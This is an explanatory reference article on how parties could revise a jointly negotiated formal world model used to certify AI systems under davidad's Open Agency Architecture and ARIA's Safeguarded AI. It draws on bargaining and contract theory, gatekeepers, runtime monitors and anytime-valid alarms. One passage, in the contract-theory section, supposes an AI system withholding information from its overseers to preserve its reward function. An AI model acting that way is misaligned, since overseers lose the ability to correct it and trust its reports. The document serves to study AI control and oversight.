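# Revising a jointly agreed AI world model as new evidence arrives

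## What the parties agree on and how it can be wrong

A jointly agreed AI world model is a formal description of some part of the world that several parties, such as states or companies, negotiate and then use to judge AI systems. Under such proposals, the parties deploy a system only when they have a mathematical proof that it behaves acceptably in the world as the model describes it. Rivals might accept this arrangement because each can inspect the model and run the proof checker on its own machines, so it requires little trust. But the proof applies only to the world as modeled, and the model will be wrong somewhere. Whoever corrects it changes which AI systems pass, and therefore what each party gets from the agreement.

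No coalition has yet negotiated a model like this. The evidence about revising one comes from written proposals, contract theory and experiments, and treaties whose members have had to revise technical terms. These sources vary widely in quality, and only the proposals address the content of the agreement itself.

### The Open Agency Architecture

The idea goes back mainly to David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he asked how people could use powerful AI to end the "acute risk period", roughly the years when somebody's badly controlled AI might cause a catastrophe, without the powerful AI causing one itself. His design separates jobs that a single trained network would blend together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. He points to MuZero, a game-playing program that plans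 with a learned model, as a sign that the separation need not reduce capability much.

The first step is building the world model. AI services turn scientific data and human suggestions into formal descriptions, which people review much as programmers review each other's code. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, describes a model that covers many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, and uses the fine-grained laws only where they matter. For example, modelling a robot crossing a room requires no chemistry unless someone is running an experiment there. Because scientists hold competing theories, the result would be more like a collection of models than a single one. A version-control system would record each edit and who has accepted it.

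Then the parties set out what they want. Other AI services help them write their wishes in the model's vocabulary, and some of these services search for scenarios that satisfy every written wish but that people would still hate. The conjecture is that a list of limits on what may happen is enough for safety, so this stage does not try to capture all human values. Kolly and Segerie compare this to protecting people's hearing, which someone who understands nothing about music can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

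Developers use the model and the parties' wishes to train policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error inside the simulated world. They repeat this for many weightings of the wishes, which produces a set of candidate policies. A checker then searches for the worst outcomes that the model allows each candidate to bring about, and tries to prove a bound on them. Highly capable but untrusted AI can suggest where to look for a proof, because a bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot get a false proof accepted. This was a long way off in 2023. Kolly and Segerie report that methods for verifying neural networks could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that checks on policies from reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments.

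A bargaining solver chooses among the candidate policies. It computes what each policy is worth to each party and selects one where no alternative would benefit one party without hurting another. People can still veto the selected policy. In davidad's scheme, the parties receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide whether to deploy it by something like a weighted majority vote.

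The winning policy works at a high level of abstraction and delegates concrete tasks to short-lived task policies. It relies on a large ensemble of state estimators to assess the current situation, and it runs under a time limit that the founding coalition might set at several decades.

This approach depends on several unproven hypotheses, including that humans and AI together can write a world model that is both accurate enough and understandable to people. davidad argued that if any hypothesis fails, the failure will show before deployment, so the attempt will flop without causing a catastrophe. That seems right for the proof stage, where researchers will know whether they have found a proof. It is much less convincing for the world model, because reviewers can more easily tell that a model is unfinished than that a finished one leaves something out.

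### The terms, with a power grid as the example

Two years later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reduced this and several related agendas to a world model, a specification and a verifier that produces the proof. The examples below use an electricity grid, and their numbers are invented.

- A world model is a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. Example: equations for how demand, generator output and line temperatures change from minute to minute, given what the controller does.
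- A specification is a formal statement, in the world model's vocabulary, of which outcomes are acceptable. Example: in any month, the chance of a blackout is at most 5 in 10,000.
- A policy is the rule by which the deployed AI system chooses its actions. Example: a neural network that reads current demand and sets the output of each generator.
- A certificate is a machine-checkable proof that the policy meets the specification if the world model is right. Example: a file, which a small trusted program can check step by step, proving that the network keeps the modelled grid within the blackout limit.
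- A credal set is a set of probability distributions that takes the place of a single one, so that a guarantee must hold for every member. Example: all forecasts that put the chance of a cold snap next month between 5% and 15%.

A real specification would be subtler than the blackout limit. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of a cap on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Checking this cap requires a model of what would have happened otherwise, so the parties have to agree on much more than the observable facts.

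### What a certificate covers

The credal set is where the parties' ignorance goes. Inside each member distribution, every event has a definite probability. Between members there are no weights at all, and only the worst one counts. Written out, for a policy π, a credal set C and a limit δ, the certificate proves that

P(violation under π) ≤ δ for every P in C.

Suppose the network's blackout risk is 20 in 10,000 in a month with a cold snap and 1 in 10,000 in a month without. If q is the chance of a cold snap, the overall risk, in units of one in 10,000, is 20q + (1 − q), or 1 + 19q. Over the agreed range the risk is highest at q = 15%, where it comes to 3.85. That is below the limit of 5, so the policy passes. (The risk is a straight line in q, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.)

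Now suppose the true chance of a cold snap, q, is 30%. The risk is then 6.7, and the policy violates the specification. The certificate's proof is still valid, but it covers only grids where q is between 5% and 15%. The policy can still meet the specification outside the credal set, as it does at q = 18%, where the risk is 4.42. But the certificate gives no assurance either way there, so the parties need a new proof.

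In the form Dalrymple describes, a certificate establishes that if some precondition is true of the system at the start, then the probability of a given outcome at a later time lies within certain bounds. A false precondition therefore voids the guarantee, just as a wrong equation does.

One response is to lower the guaranteed probability to account for possible errors in the model. In a simple version from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the specification covers n steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With hourly steps over a year, n is 8,760, and keeping the overall figure at 99% requires an ε of about one in a million. A bigger problem is estimating ε. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails, but they have no comparable record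 for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Such a mechanism would also make the model wrong every time the relevant conditions recur, rather than at random hours. Training makes this worse because searching for policies that score well in the model tends to find ones that exploit its errors.

Some people conclude that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right. They also argue that an AI able to carry out long and dangerous plans reliably must have accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But the proposal needs a model that several governments can read, audit and sign, and an accurate model inside a capable AI need not be one.

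### Four kinds of error

A wide credal set helps more with some errors in the agreed picture than with others. How much it helps determines whether the parties can prepare for an error in advance or have to renegotiate after it.

The easy case is a quantity outside its agreed range, like the 30% chance of a cold snap. The parties can prevent this error by agreeing on a wide enough range. A range up to 35% would have included the true value. But the network above would then have failed the check, with a worst-case risk of 7.65. The developers would have had to find a policy that keeps more generators in reserve, which costs money every month, including mild ones.

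A missing mechanism is harder to cover. Say the model includes home batteries and the price of electricity, but omits the fact that thousands of batteries start charging at once when the price drops. The model has terms for everything involved and lacks only the link between them. A wide set can help if the parties allow for effects without knowing their causes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and readably. In their proposal, the model lists a set of things each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to confirm that the policy is acceptable for every one of them. On the grid, the parties could let demand jump by up to 3 gigawatts at any time for any reason. The guarantee would then cover a 2-gigawatt battery surge that no one foresaw, but not a 5-gigawatt one.

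The model can also lack a relevant concept. Suppose a company starts to pool home batteries and electric cars and sell their combined output as if they were one power station. The model has power stations and customers, but the pool is partly both. Adding distributions to a credal set can't fix this, because every distribution assigns probabilities only to states that the model's vocabulary can describe. Slack in total demand may still account for some of the pool's physical effects. But if the parties agreed that the controller must not disconnect customers, neither slack nor a wider range of probabilities determines whether that rule covers the pool. The parties have to add the concept and then rebase the specification, which means rewriting it so that it keeps its intended meaning under the changed model.

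The last kind of error leaves the model intact. For example, a sensor might show that a transmission line is in service when engineers have taken it down for repair. The equations and ranges are correct, but the certificate's precondition is false. A credal set can account for this if it covers the starting state as well as the dynamics. That is roughly the purpose of davidad's ensemble of state estimators, which gives a range of possible situations instead of one best guess. The guarantee still holds if that range includes the possibility that the line is down, but it probably doesn't if all the estimators rely on the same faulty sensor. The remedy is a better reading, not a revised model, although the parties can disagree about readings too.

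Kolly and Segerie make much the same distinction, writing that credal sets help with known unknowns to which nobody can attach a probability but do not solve the problem of unknown unknowns. As one safeguard, some of the modelling services in the original design look for scenarios that the model permits but that people would find very surprising. This search can reveal that the model allows absurd things, but not that it rules out real ones, because every scenario it finds is one the model already permits.

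Making the set larger makes it harder to find an acceptable policy, because a policy has to meet the risk limit under every distribution in the set. If the grid's range for q runs from 0 to 100%, the worst-case risk is 20 against a limit of 5. If every range is widened like this, eventually no useful policy passes. The plan therefore needs sets wide enough to contain something close to reality and narrow enough to leave a workable policy. Whether such sets exist for anything as large as an economy is an open question. A commenter under davidad's post said that much of the plan's real work lies in this step and that, if the idea is sound, a toy example should exist. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had it on his list to demonstrate. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation of any size built on the theory of credal sets that davidad favours.

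### From the architecture to Safeguarded AI

In March 2024 davidad added a note to his post saying that the draft was largely out of date and that his programme thesis for Safeguarded AI had replaced it. Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

The plan in Dalrymple's thesis was narrower than the architecture. Teams would build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that lets another AI system act only within limits it has verified, with a cautious backup policy for when verification of the main policy fails. They would demonstrate it in at least one practical domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple wanted application areas where the science is settled and the system is predictable in principle. This is a sensible way to get a first result, but missing mechanisms and missing concepts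 are rare in such areas, so a success there would be weak evidence about models that rivals dispute.

The international ambition remained as a theory of change. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, the leading players could rationally agree to follow the safe route together if scientists around the world came to believe that this route would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

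In November 2025, close to the application deadline, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have picked no winner. The decision is not evidence that the method fails. If anything, general-purpose AI that is good at proofs makes the checking stage easier.

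The other change, in May 2026, bears more directly on joint models. Nora Ammann, who had taken over as programme director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely", and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient instead. The £18 million once set aside for machine learning went to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had sounded even more pessimistic in January. In a Guardian interview relayed in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he doubted that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems would arrive in time, given the economic pressure.

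Some of the methods needed for a multi-party agreement are still being studied. Ammann still has a research strand on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks, including quantitative bargaining solutions. She also still wants modelling languages that handle both ordinary probability and the unweighted uncertainty in a credal set. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed a budget of £59 million for the programme and a mix of active and closed theory projects. The programme ends in late 2027. Most of its current applications, such as verified software and control systems, seem to be ones where a single organisation could own the model, so the work may produce good tools without showing much about how rivals could revise a model together.

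Diplomacy has not filled the gap. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but not to cooperate on technology. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent listed the aims before the Shenzhen summit in November as preventing misunderstandings, sharing best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and opening a direct channel for serious incidents.

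The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit on 19 November brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI a day after the meeting, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

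None of these accounts mentions a formal model that the two governments would share. The closest thing is a threshold for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that the two sides would have to agree on one. A world model would need thousands of jointly defined technical terms like this.

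## Why correcting the model reopens the bargain

Each of those definitions would affect who gets what. The bargaining solver relies on the world model's predictions of what each party would get from each candidate policy, so changing one fact in the model can change how the parties divide the benefits, even when nobody intended that.

### How the solver divides the benefits

Many policies usually pass the solver's test, which is that nobody could gain without someone else losing. These include some that give nearly everything to one side, so the solver needs another rule to choose among them. In the post, davidad asks for a "bargaining solution" but doesn't specify which one. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie still listed the bargaining mechanism among the things to work out before AI companies could commit to the plan. They also asked who would count as a party, how much weight each party would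 have, and how to measure each party's gains and losses in each scenario.

The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Write d_A and d_B for those amounts, and u_A and u_B for what a policy gives to parties A and B. The rule selects the policy with the largest value of

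(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

Because the formula multiplies the two gains, a policy that leaves either party with almost no gain scores badly. Nash proved that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

- No alternative would benefit one party without hurting the other.
- Parties in identical positions get identical amounts.
- The units in which a party measures its utility make no difference.
- Removing policies that the rule would not have selected anyway leaves the selection unchanged.

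The proof assumes that the parties can also agree on a lottery between policies. davidad's solver allows this, and would take its random numbers from a public source that everyone can verify.

Suppose countries A and B share one controller for a joint power grid. In this invented example, the candidate policies split 100 units of benefit between them in every possible proportion, and each country would get 20 units by running its own grid alone. The solver maximises (u_A − 20) × (80 − u_A), which peaks at u_A = 50, so each country gets 50 units. Engineers then find an error in the model.

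The correction may change which policies are feasible. Suppose a power line in A overheats more easily than the model assumed, so every policy that gives A more than 40 units now breaks the blackout limit. The solver then gives A the maximum allowed, 40 units, and gives B 60.

A correction may instead change what the policies are worth. Suppose it shows that joint control wears out A's generators, so that A loses 10 units under any shared policy and nothing if it runs its grid alone. The solver now gives 55 units to A and 45 to B. After subtracting the loss from wear, A also has 45, so B has taken on half of the loss even though the wear is to A's generators.

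The correction may instead move the disagreement point. Suppose A's own grid is sturdier than anyone thought, and A would get 40 units without a deal. Every shared policy is as safe and valuable as before, but the solver now maximises (u_A − 40) × (80 − u_A), which gives A 60 units and B 40. B loses 10 units because of a fact about equipment that the shared controller may never use, so B has a good reason to question the correction.

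Some corrections don't change the outcome. If the overheating line had ruled out only the policies that gave A more than 60, the solver would still have chosen an even split, by the last of Nash's conditions. Other bargaining rules are more sensitive to such corrections. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, takes account of the most that each party could have got, so A would have dropped from 50 to 44 under that rule. A coalition that expects to revise its model frequently should probably count this in favour of Nash's rule.

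### The compute-cap case

The rest of this reference uses one invented example with fixed numbers. Two blocs, A and B, agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI system. They base the cap on their world model, which predicts how large a training run must be to become dangerous. New evidence later shows that training runs become dangerous at a smaller size, so correcting the model would lower the cap.

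A has the larger data centres and was counting on training runs just under the old cap. Losing those runs hurts A more than the added safety helps it. B had few such plans and gains mostly safety. Compared with keeping the old model, the revision is worth −5 to A and +20 to B, a total of +15. These figures apply if both blocs believe the evidence.

If the blocs cannot pay each other, A vetoes the revision, and the cap stays at a level both know to be dangerous.

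If they can make payments, any sum between 5 and 20 from B to A leaves both better off than the old model does. Here the disagreement point is simply the old model staying in force, so each bloc's gain starts from zero. For a payment t, Nash's rule maximises (t − 5) × (20 − t), and the answer is 12.5. Each bloc ends up 7.5 ahead, which is an equal split of the joint gain. The payment is two and a half times A's actual loss. A can get the extra 7.5 because nothing changes without its consent, and economists call this use of blocking power hold-up. (A's position would be weaker if the old policy were about to expire.)

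So far we have assumed that the evidence arrives at no cost. Suppose instead that finding it would cost B 10. B's share of the gain is only 7.5, so it would lose 2.5 by searching and decides not to, even though the joint gain of 15 is well above the cost. The blocs could split the cost at 5 each, which would leave both 2.5 ahead. But A would have to commit money before anyone knew the answer, and it could not easily check how hard B had searched.

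A may also find the evidence first, which is quite likely if A runs the largest training jobs. If the coalition would impose the lower cap without compensation, A loses 5 by reporting the evidence, so it hides it.

| Once the evidence is public | A's gain | B's gain | Would B spend 10 to find it? | Would A report it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A can veto, no payments | 0 | 0 | No | It has no reason to |
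| A can veto, B pays 12.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 | No | Yes |
| Coalition imposes the revision, no compensation | −5 | +20 | Yes | No |

None of these arrangements gets B to search and A to report. A payment between 5 and 10, fixed in advance, would achieve both, but the blocs would have to know these figures before they had the evidence.

### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly with companies in mind. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, studied companies that invest in equipment worth much more with their current trading partner than with anyone else. The partner can then threaten to cancel the contract to capture some of that extra value, called a quasi-rent. Klein and his coauthors expected the cost of contracting to rise faster than the cost of merging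 as quasi-rents grow, so companies would tend to merge. Rival blocs can't merge, but they may still build up quasi-rents, for example by planning their chip industries around an agreed cap.

Oliver Williamson called it a "fundamental transformation" when a company that could have chosen among many partners becomes dependent on one. Two blocs that lead in AI may have no alternative partner even before they sign, so their dependence begins earlier.

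Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the formal theory in 1986. It covers cases where both sides can observe what has happened but neither can prove it to a court. Each side expects to renegotiate and share the gains from its earlier investments, so it invests too little. B's refusal to spend 10 on research is an example. Grossman and Hart argued that ownership can reduce the damage, because an owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore developed the idea further in 1990. In a coalition, the nearest thing to ownership is the right to decide what goes into the model where the agreement leaves it open. If B alone held that right in the compute-cap case, B would do the research, but A would keep its own findings to itself, as the bottom row of the table shows.

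Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the reward function that a designer gives an AI system to a contract that a principal gives an agent. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. No real contract does this. One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They argue that gaps in reward functions are just as routine, and for similar reasons: designers can't think of everything, adding detail takes more effort, and some goals are beyond what current methods can implement.

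Contracts also have gaps because the parties behave strategically. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that this carried over less obviously to their own subject, since a designer doesn't haggle with a machine over its reward function. With a joint world model, however, governments or companies do the haggling, so contract theory arguably fits this case better than the one they wrote about. Several of the reasons they collected apply directly:

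- A party that knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet, because raising it would reveal information that lowers the contract's value to that party. A does this when it hides the evidence.
- The parties may choose not to cover every contingency because the research would be biased and wasteful. If the coalition imposes revisions without compensation, B would spend up to 20 on finding evidence that is worth only 15 to the two blocs together.
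- The parties may leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more, or to let a third party fill the gaps. Any coalition that expects to revise its model has signed a contract of this kind.

They also raise a possibility that has no counterpart among human traders. A robot that predicts people may rewrite its reward function could withhold information from them to preserve that function. If a coalition relied on its deployed AI system for much of the data about how well the model was doing, a system capable of such planning would have a motive like A's.

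### Can a clever contract avoid the problem?

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that this theory underestimates what contracts can do. Two parties may be unable to prove an event in court, or even to describe it beforehand. But if both will observe it and can foresee what it might be worth to them, they can sign a contract whose rules make honest reporting the best strategy. Instead of listing every possible discovery about dangerous training in advance, the blocs would then only have to report what a discovery was worth, under rules that penalize lying.

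Such games are based on a 1988 design by John Moore and Rafael Repullo. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory test of a simple version. A buyer and a seller trade a good that is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. They want the price to be half the value, so 35 or 10. Both know the value, but no court can verify it.

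1. The buyer announces that the value is high or low.
2. The seller accepts the announcement, and they trade at half the announced value, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives a new offer. The offered price is 25 if the announcement was low and 75 if it was high.
4. If the buyer accepts the offer, the seller collects the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller also pays a fine of 25.

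Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer claims it is worth 20. If the seller challenges, the buyer does best to accept the new offer, which leaves 70 − 25 − 25 = 20, because refusing means losing 25. The seller will challenge, since doing so earns 50 and accepting the lie earns only 10. The buyer therefore gets 20 by lying but would have gotten 35 by telling the truth. If the good really is worth 20, the buyer would refuse to pay 25 for it, and a seller who challenged would lose 25. In theory, then, every buyer tells the truth and no seller challenges.

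The usual reply, made by Hart and Moore among others, is that the parties can renegotiate these rules too. When a buyer refuses the new offer, both sides owe fines and lose a trade that would have benefited both, so they would be better off replacing the contract with a new one. If both expect to do that, the punishments no longer deter anyone, and the terms return to what ordinary bargaining would produce. This problem seems especially serious for sovereign blocs, which have no court above them to collect the fines. Deposits with a neutral bank might help, as long as the bank kept the money even when both blocs asked for it back.

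The mechanism worked poorly even with fines that nobody could escape. Aghion and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play it for 20 rounds, with a computer as the arbitrator. In the ten rounds where both sides knew the value for certain, 30.8% of buyers' announcements about a high-value good were lies. Buyers lied this often although sellers mostly responded correctly, challenging 93.4% of the lies and only 4.1% of the truthful high announcements.

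The buyers were afraid that sellers would challenge them for telling the truth. In a follow-up with 90 people, buyers put the chance of this at 30.4% on average, when the true rate was 9.1%. They put the chance that a seller would challenge a lie at 58.7%, when the true rate was 85.0%. Using the payoffs above, a buyer with those average beliefs expects about 37 from lying and 17 from honesty. At the true rates, lying earned about 26 and honesty about 30. Buyers who always lied never found this out, because they never saw how sellers reacted to the truth. Most of the buyers who told the truth also believed that honesty was costing them money, so they were honest more because of their scruples than because of the mechanism.

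Then the experimenters made the information slightly unreliable. When each side's signal about the value was wrong 5% of the time, the share of lies rose to 45.9%, and at 10% it reached 52.2%. In a further test, signals that were wrong only 1% of the time raised lying to about the same level as the 5% error rate had. Theory predicts that unreliable signals can let sellers profit by challenging honest buyers. Suppose a buyer sees a low signal, reports it honestly and is challenged. If the buyer assumes that the seller is honest too, one of their two signals must be wrong, and the good is worth 45 on average, so it makes sense to accept the offer at 25.

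A simpler version, which barred sellers from challenging high announcements, greatly reduced lying when both sides knew the value. It did not solve the problem when signals were unreliable, and it cannot work where both parties have something to report, as both blocs do in the compute-cap case. Two blocs' estimates of where dangerous training begins would surely be less reliable than a signal that is right 95% of the time. The students mostly understood the rules but lacked confidence that the other side would play sensibly. Governments would study the rules more carefully, but rival governments may well have even less of that confidence.

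### Resentment about terms

Standard theory also assumes that the parties carry out new terms once they agree on them. Hart and Moore dropped this assumption in 2008. In their theory, a contract shapes what people feel entitled to, and someone who gets less retaliates by doing the job badly in ways that no contract can forbid, which they called shading. A contract that leaves the price open can adapt to events, but it can also leave a party feeling shortchanged.

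Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea with 328 students in Zurich. Buyers and sellers traded a product that was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. The seller's production cost was 20 with 80% probability and 80 otherwise. Delivering low quality cost the seller 5 extra, so a purely selfish seller would never do it. Anyone who failed to trade got 10.

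Before the cost was known, each buyer chose between two kinds of contract, and two sellers competed for the contract in an auction. A rigid contract fixed a price that was always too low to cover the high cost, so there was no trade in the unlikely case that the cost was high. A flexible contract set a range of prices up to 140, and the buyer picked a price from it after both sides had seen the cost. If everyone were selfish, buyers would always choose the flexible contract, pay the minimum and receive normal quality.

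| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price when cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Buyers with flexible contracts paid more and got worse quality, and half of all the contracts that buyers chose were rigid. With normal quality throughout, the average joint profit would have been 108 under the flexible contract and 100 under the rigid one. Both actually produced about 96, so shading had cancelled the whole advantage of being able to adapt.

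Two variations on the experiment are relevant to a coalition. When Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, buyers facing a high-cost seller had only one possible price. Normal quality in those cases rose from 70% to 95%, although sellers earned slightly less. When they replaced the auction with a random draw from the same prices, normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, and buyers chose rigid contracts only 28% of the time. Normal quality under rigid contracts fell to 67% in an earlier variant without competition, where buyers knew the price before choosing a contract. Sellers seem to have tolerated a low fixed price mainly when a market had set it. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder likewise found in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* that a contract stops working as a reference point when competition does not set its terms.

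An agreement that lets the compute cap move within a range as evidence comes in resembles the flexible contract. Each bloc may feel entitled to the end of the range that suits it, and a disappointed bloc has many ways to shade, such as sending data late or assigning its weakest staff to inspections. The experiment suggests keeping the range narrow. It gives less support for fixing the cap outright, because two blocs with no other partners are closer to the version without an auction, in which people also resented fixed terms. Renegotiation may not remove the resentment either. In a follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that the basic effect persisted when people could renegotiate.

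These results come from students trading for small sums, and governments may be more or less spiteful. A bigger limitation for a joint world model is that the experiment did not test unequal information, since buyers and sellers both saw the true cost. Hart and Moore argued that when information is even slightly unequal, an informal promise to let terms follow the facts is likely to cause resentment, because each side can convince itself that the facts support its position. In the compute-cap case, A may never have to hide anything, because its experts can sincerely find the evidence weaker than B's experts do when accepting it would leave A's bloc worse off by 5.

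## Detecting that the model is wrong

If each bloc's experts sincerely read evidence in their own side's favour, it makes sense for the blocs to agree on how to read it before any exists. The proposals for safe AI already have a natural place for such a rule. Because the world model is expected to contain errors, the proposals include software that checks it against reality while the AI system is running.

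### Monitor, alarm and backup

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis calls for software that checks whether incoming data fit the world model, especially the claims that the safety proof uses. That focus helps because a model of a whole power grid makes thousands of predictions, and many can be slightly off without affecting safety. In the earlier grid example, the certificate depends on the chance of a cold snap staying between 5% and 15%, so the software should count cold snaps.

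If the data stop fitting the world model, the monitor raises an alarm and the deployment software disables the main policy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling the policy can be dangerous, as in a self-driving car on the road. A backup policy therefore takes over and brings the system to a safe state. It performs worse than the main policy, but developers can prove that it meets its specification in a wider range of situations. In their driving example, the backup follows a shorter list of safety rules, and its own world model assumes less about the surroundings.

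A switch to a cautious controller has to come early enough to work. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a cautious one. A verifier looks at least two steps ahead and checks that the cautious controller could still recover from wherever the advanced one would go. If it couldn't, the cautious controller takes over at the next step. This requires proofs only over short periods, which are easier to find than a proof that the advanced controller is always safe. But the verifier uses the world model to work out which states are recoverable, so an error in the model can make an unrecoverable state appear recoverable. Checking the data separately partly guards against this.

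Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation is accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but its error has no proven bound. A monitor could detect when the real ball's path departs from the simulated one and switch to a backup controller.

A compute cap is harder to back up than a robot, because nobody can undo a finished training run. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, makes the general point that detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes too late for a safe intervention. The monitored event therefore has to be something the coalition can survive several times. Say that a training run has a dangerous result if the finished system shows, in isolated tests, an ability that the blocs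 agreed to prevent. The same paper lists five things to specify for every monitored condition, and the two blocs might fill them in like this:

| What to specify | Compute-cap case |
| --- | --- |
| The assumption | Each capped training run has at most a 1% chance of a dangerous result |
| The signal and how often it updates | A standard set of tests after every run |
| The threshold | Accumulated evidence of 20, on the scale explained below |
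| The response and its deadline | A lower cap, in force before the next run starts |
| Who confirms or resolves the alarm | A joint inspection body |

### Why monitor a system with a guarantee?

Ammann's post answered critiques that included Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds commented under the post that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. Ammann holds that the guarantee was always about a model of the world, and that monitoring adds another layer of defence against differences between the model and the world. She kept monitoring in the 2026 version of the thesis for the same reason.

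Hatfield-Dodds seems right about the word "guaranteed", since a guarantee that holds only while a monitor raises no alarm is conditional. Another commenter, who works on the approach, said the word is a misnomer if the approach only adds some imperfect layers of protection to others. But the proof still makes the monitor more useful, because it supplies a list of premises to check. Someone monitoring an unverified system has to guess which anomalies matter.

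He also doubted that anyone can build a set of possibilities that contains the truth and is still narrow enough to prove anything useful, and he asked for a demonstration. Monitoring can't settle this, because it can show that a set is too narrow, but a long period without detected errors doesn't show that the set contains the truth.

### A test that either bloc can check at any time

Suppose the blocs want to test the 1% limit against the alternative that the true chance is 5%. An ordinary statistical test would require them to fix the number of runs in advance and check the result only once, at the end. Neither bloc would wait that long, and anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test at the 5% significance level will eventually reject a true claim.

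Tests based on e-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a number, never negative, that the blocs calculate from new data and that averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true. The simplest kind, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains, is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the alternative divided by its probability under the claim. Here that gives two possible values:

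- A run with a dangerous result (an incident) gives 0.05/0.01 = 5.
- A clean run gives 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

The blocs start at 1 and multiply by the new e-value after every run. After n runs with k incidents, the evidence against the model is

M_n = 5^k × (0.95/0.99)^(n − k).

Since 1% is a maximum, the test also has to work for every smaller chance. If the true chance is p, the average e-value is 5p + (0.95/0.99)(1 − p). This equals 1 when p is 1% and is lower for any smaller p, so the test covers the whole credal set. This is not always so easy, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that a claim covering many distributions needs a special construction. The runs don't have to be independent, as long as each has at most a 1% chance of an incident given everything that happened before it.

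Ville's inequality then limits false alarms. In the form that *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives, for every distribution P in the credal set,

P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the alarm sounds when the evidence, M_n, reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however often the blocs check and however long they continue. This is because M_n then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1, plays a game that is fair or unfavorable to her, and stops as soon as she has 20. If her chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, she would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in such a game.

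Three incidents in 20 runs bring the evidence to about 62, so the alarm sounds. Two incidents leave it at about 12, which is not enough. (Two are enough if both come within the first seven runs, before many clean runs have diluted them.)

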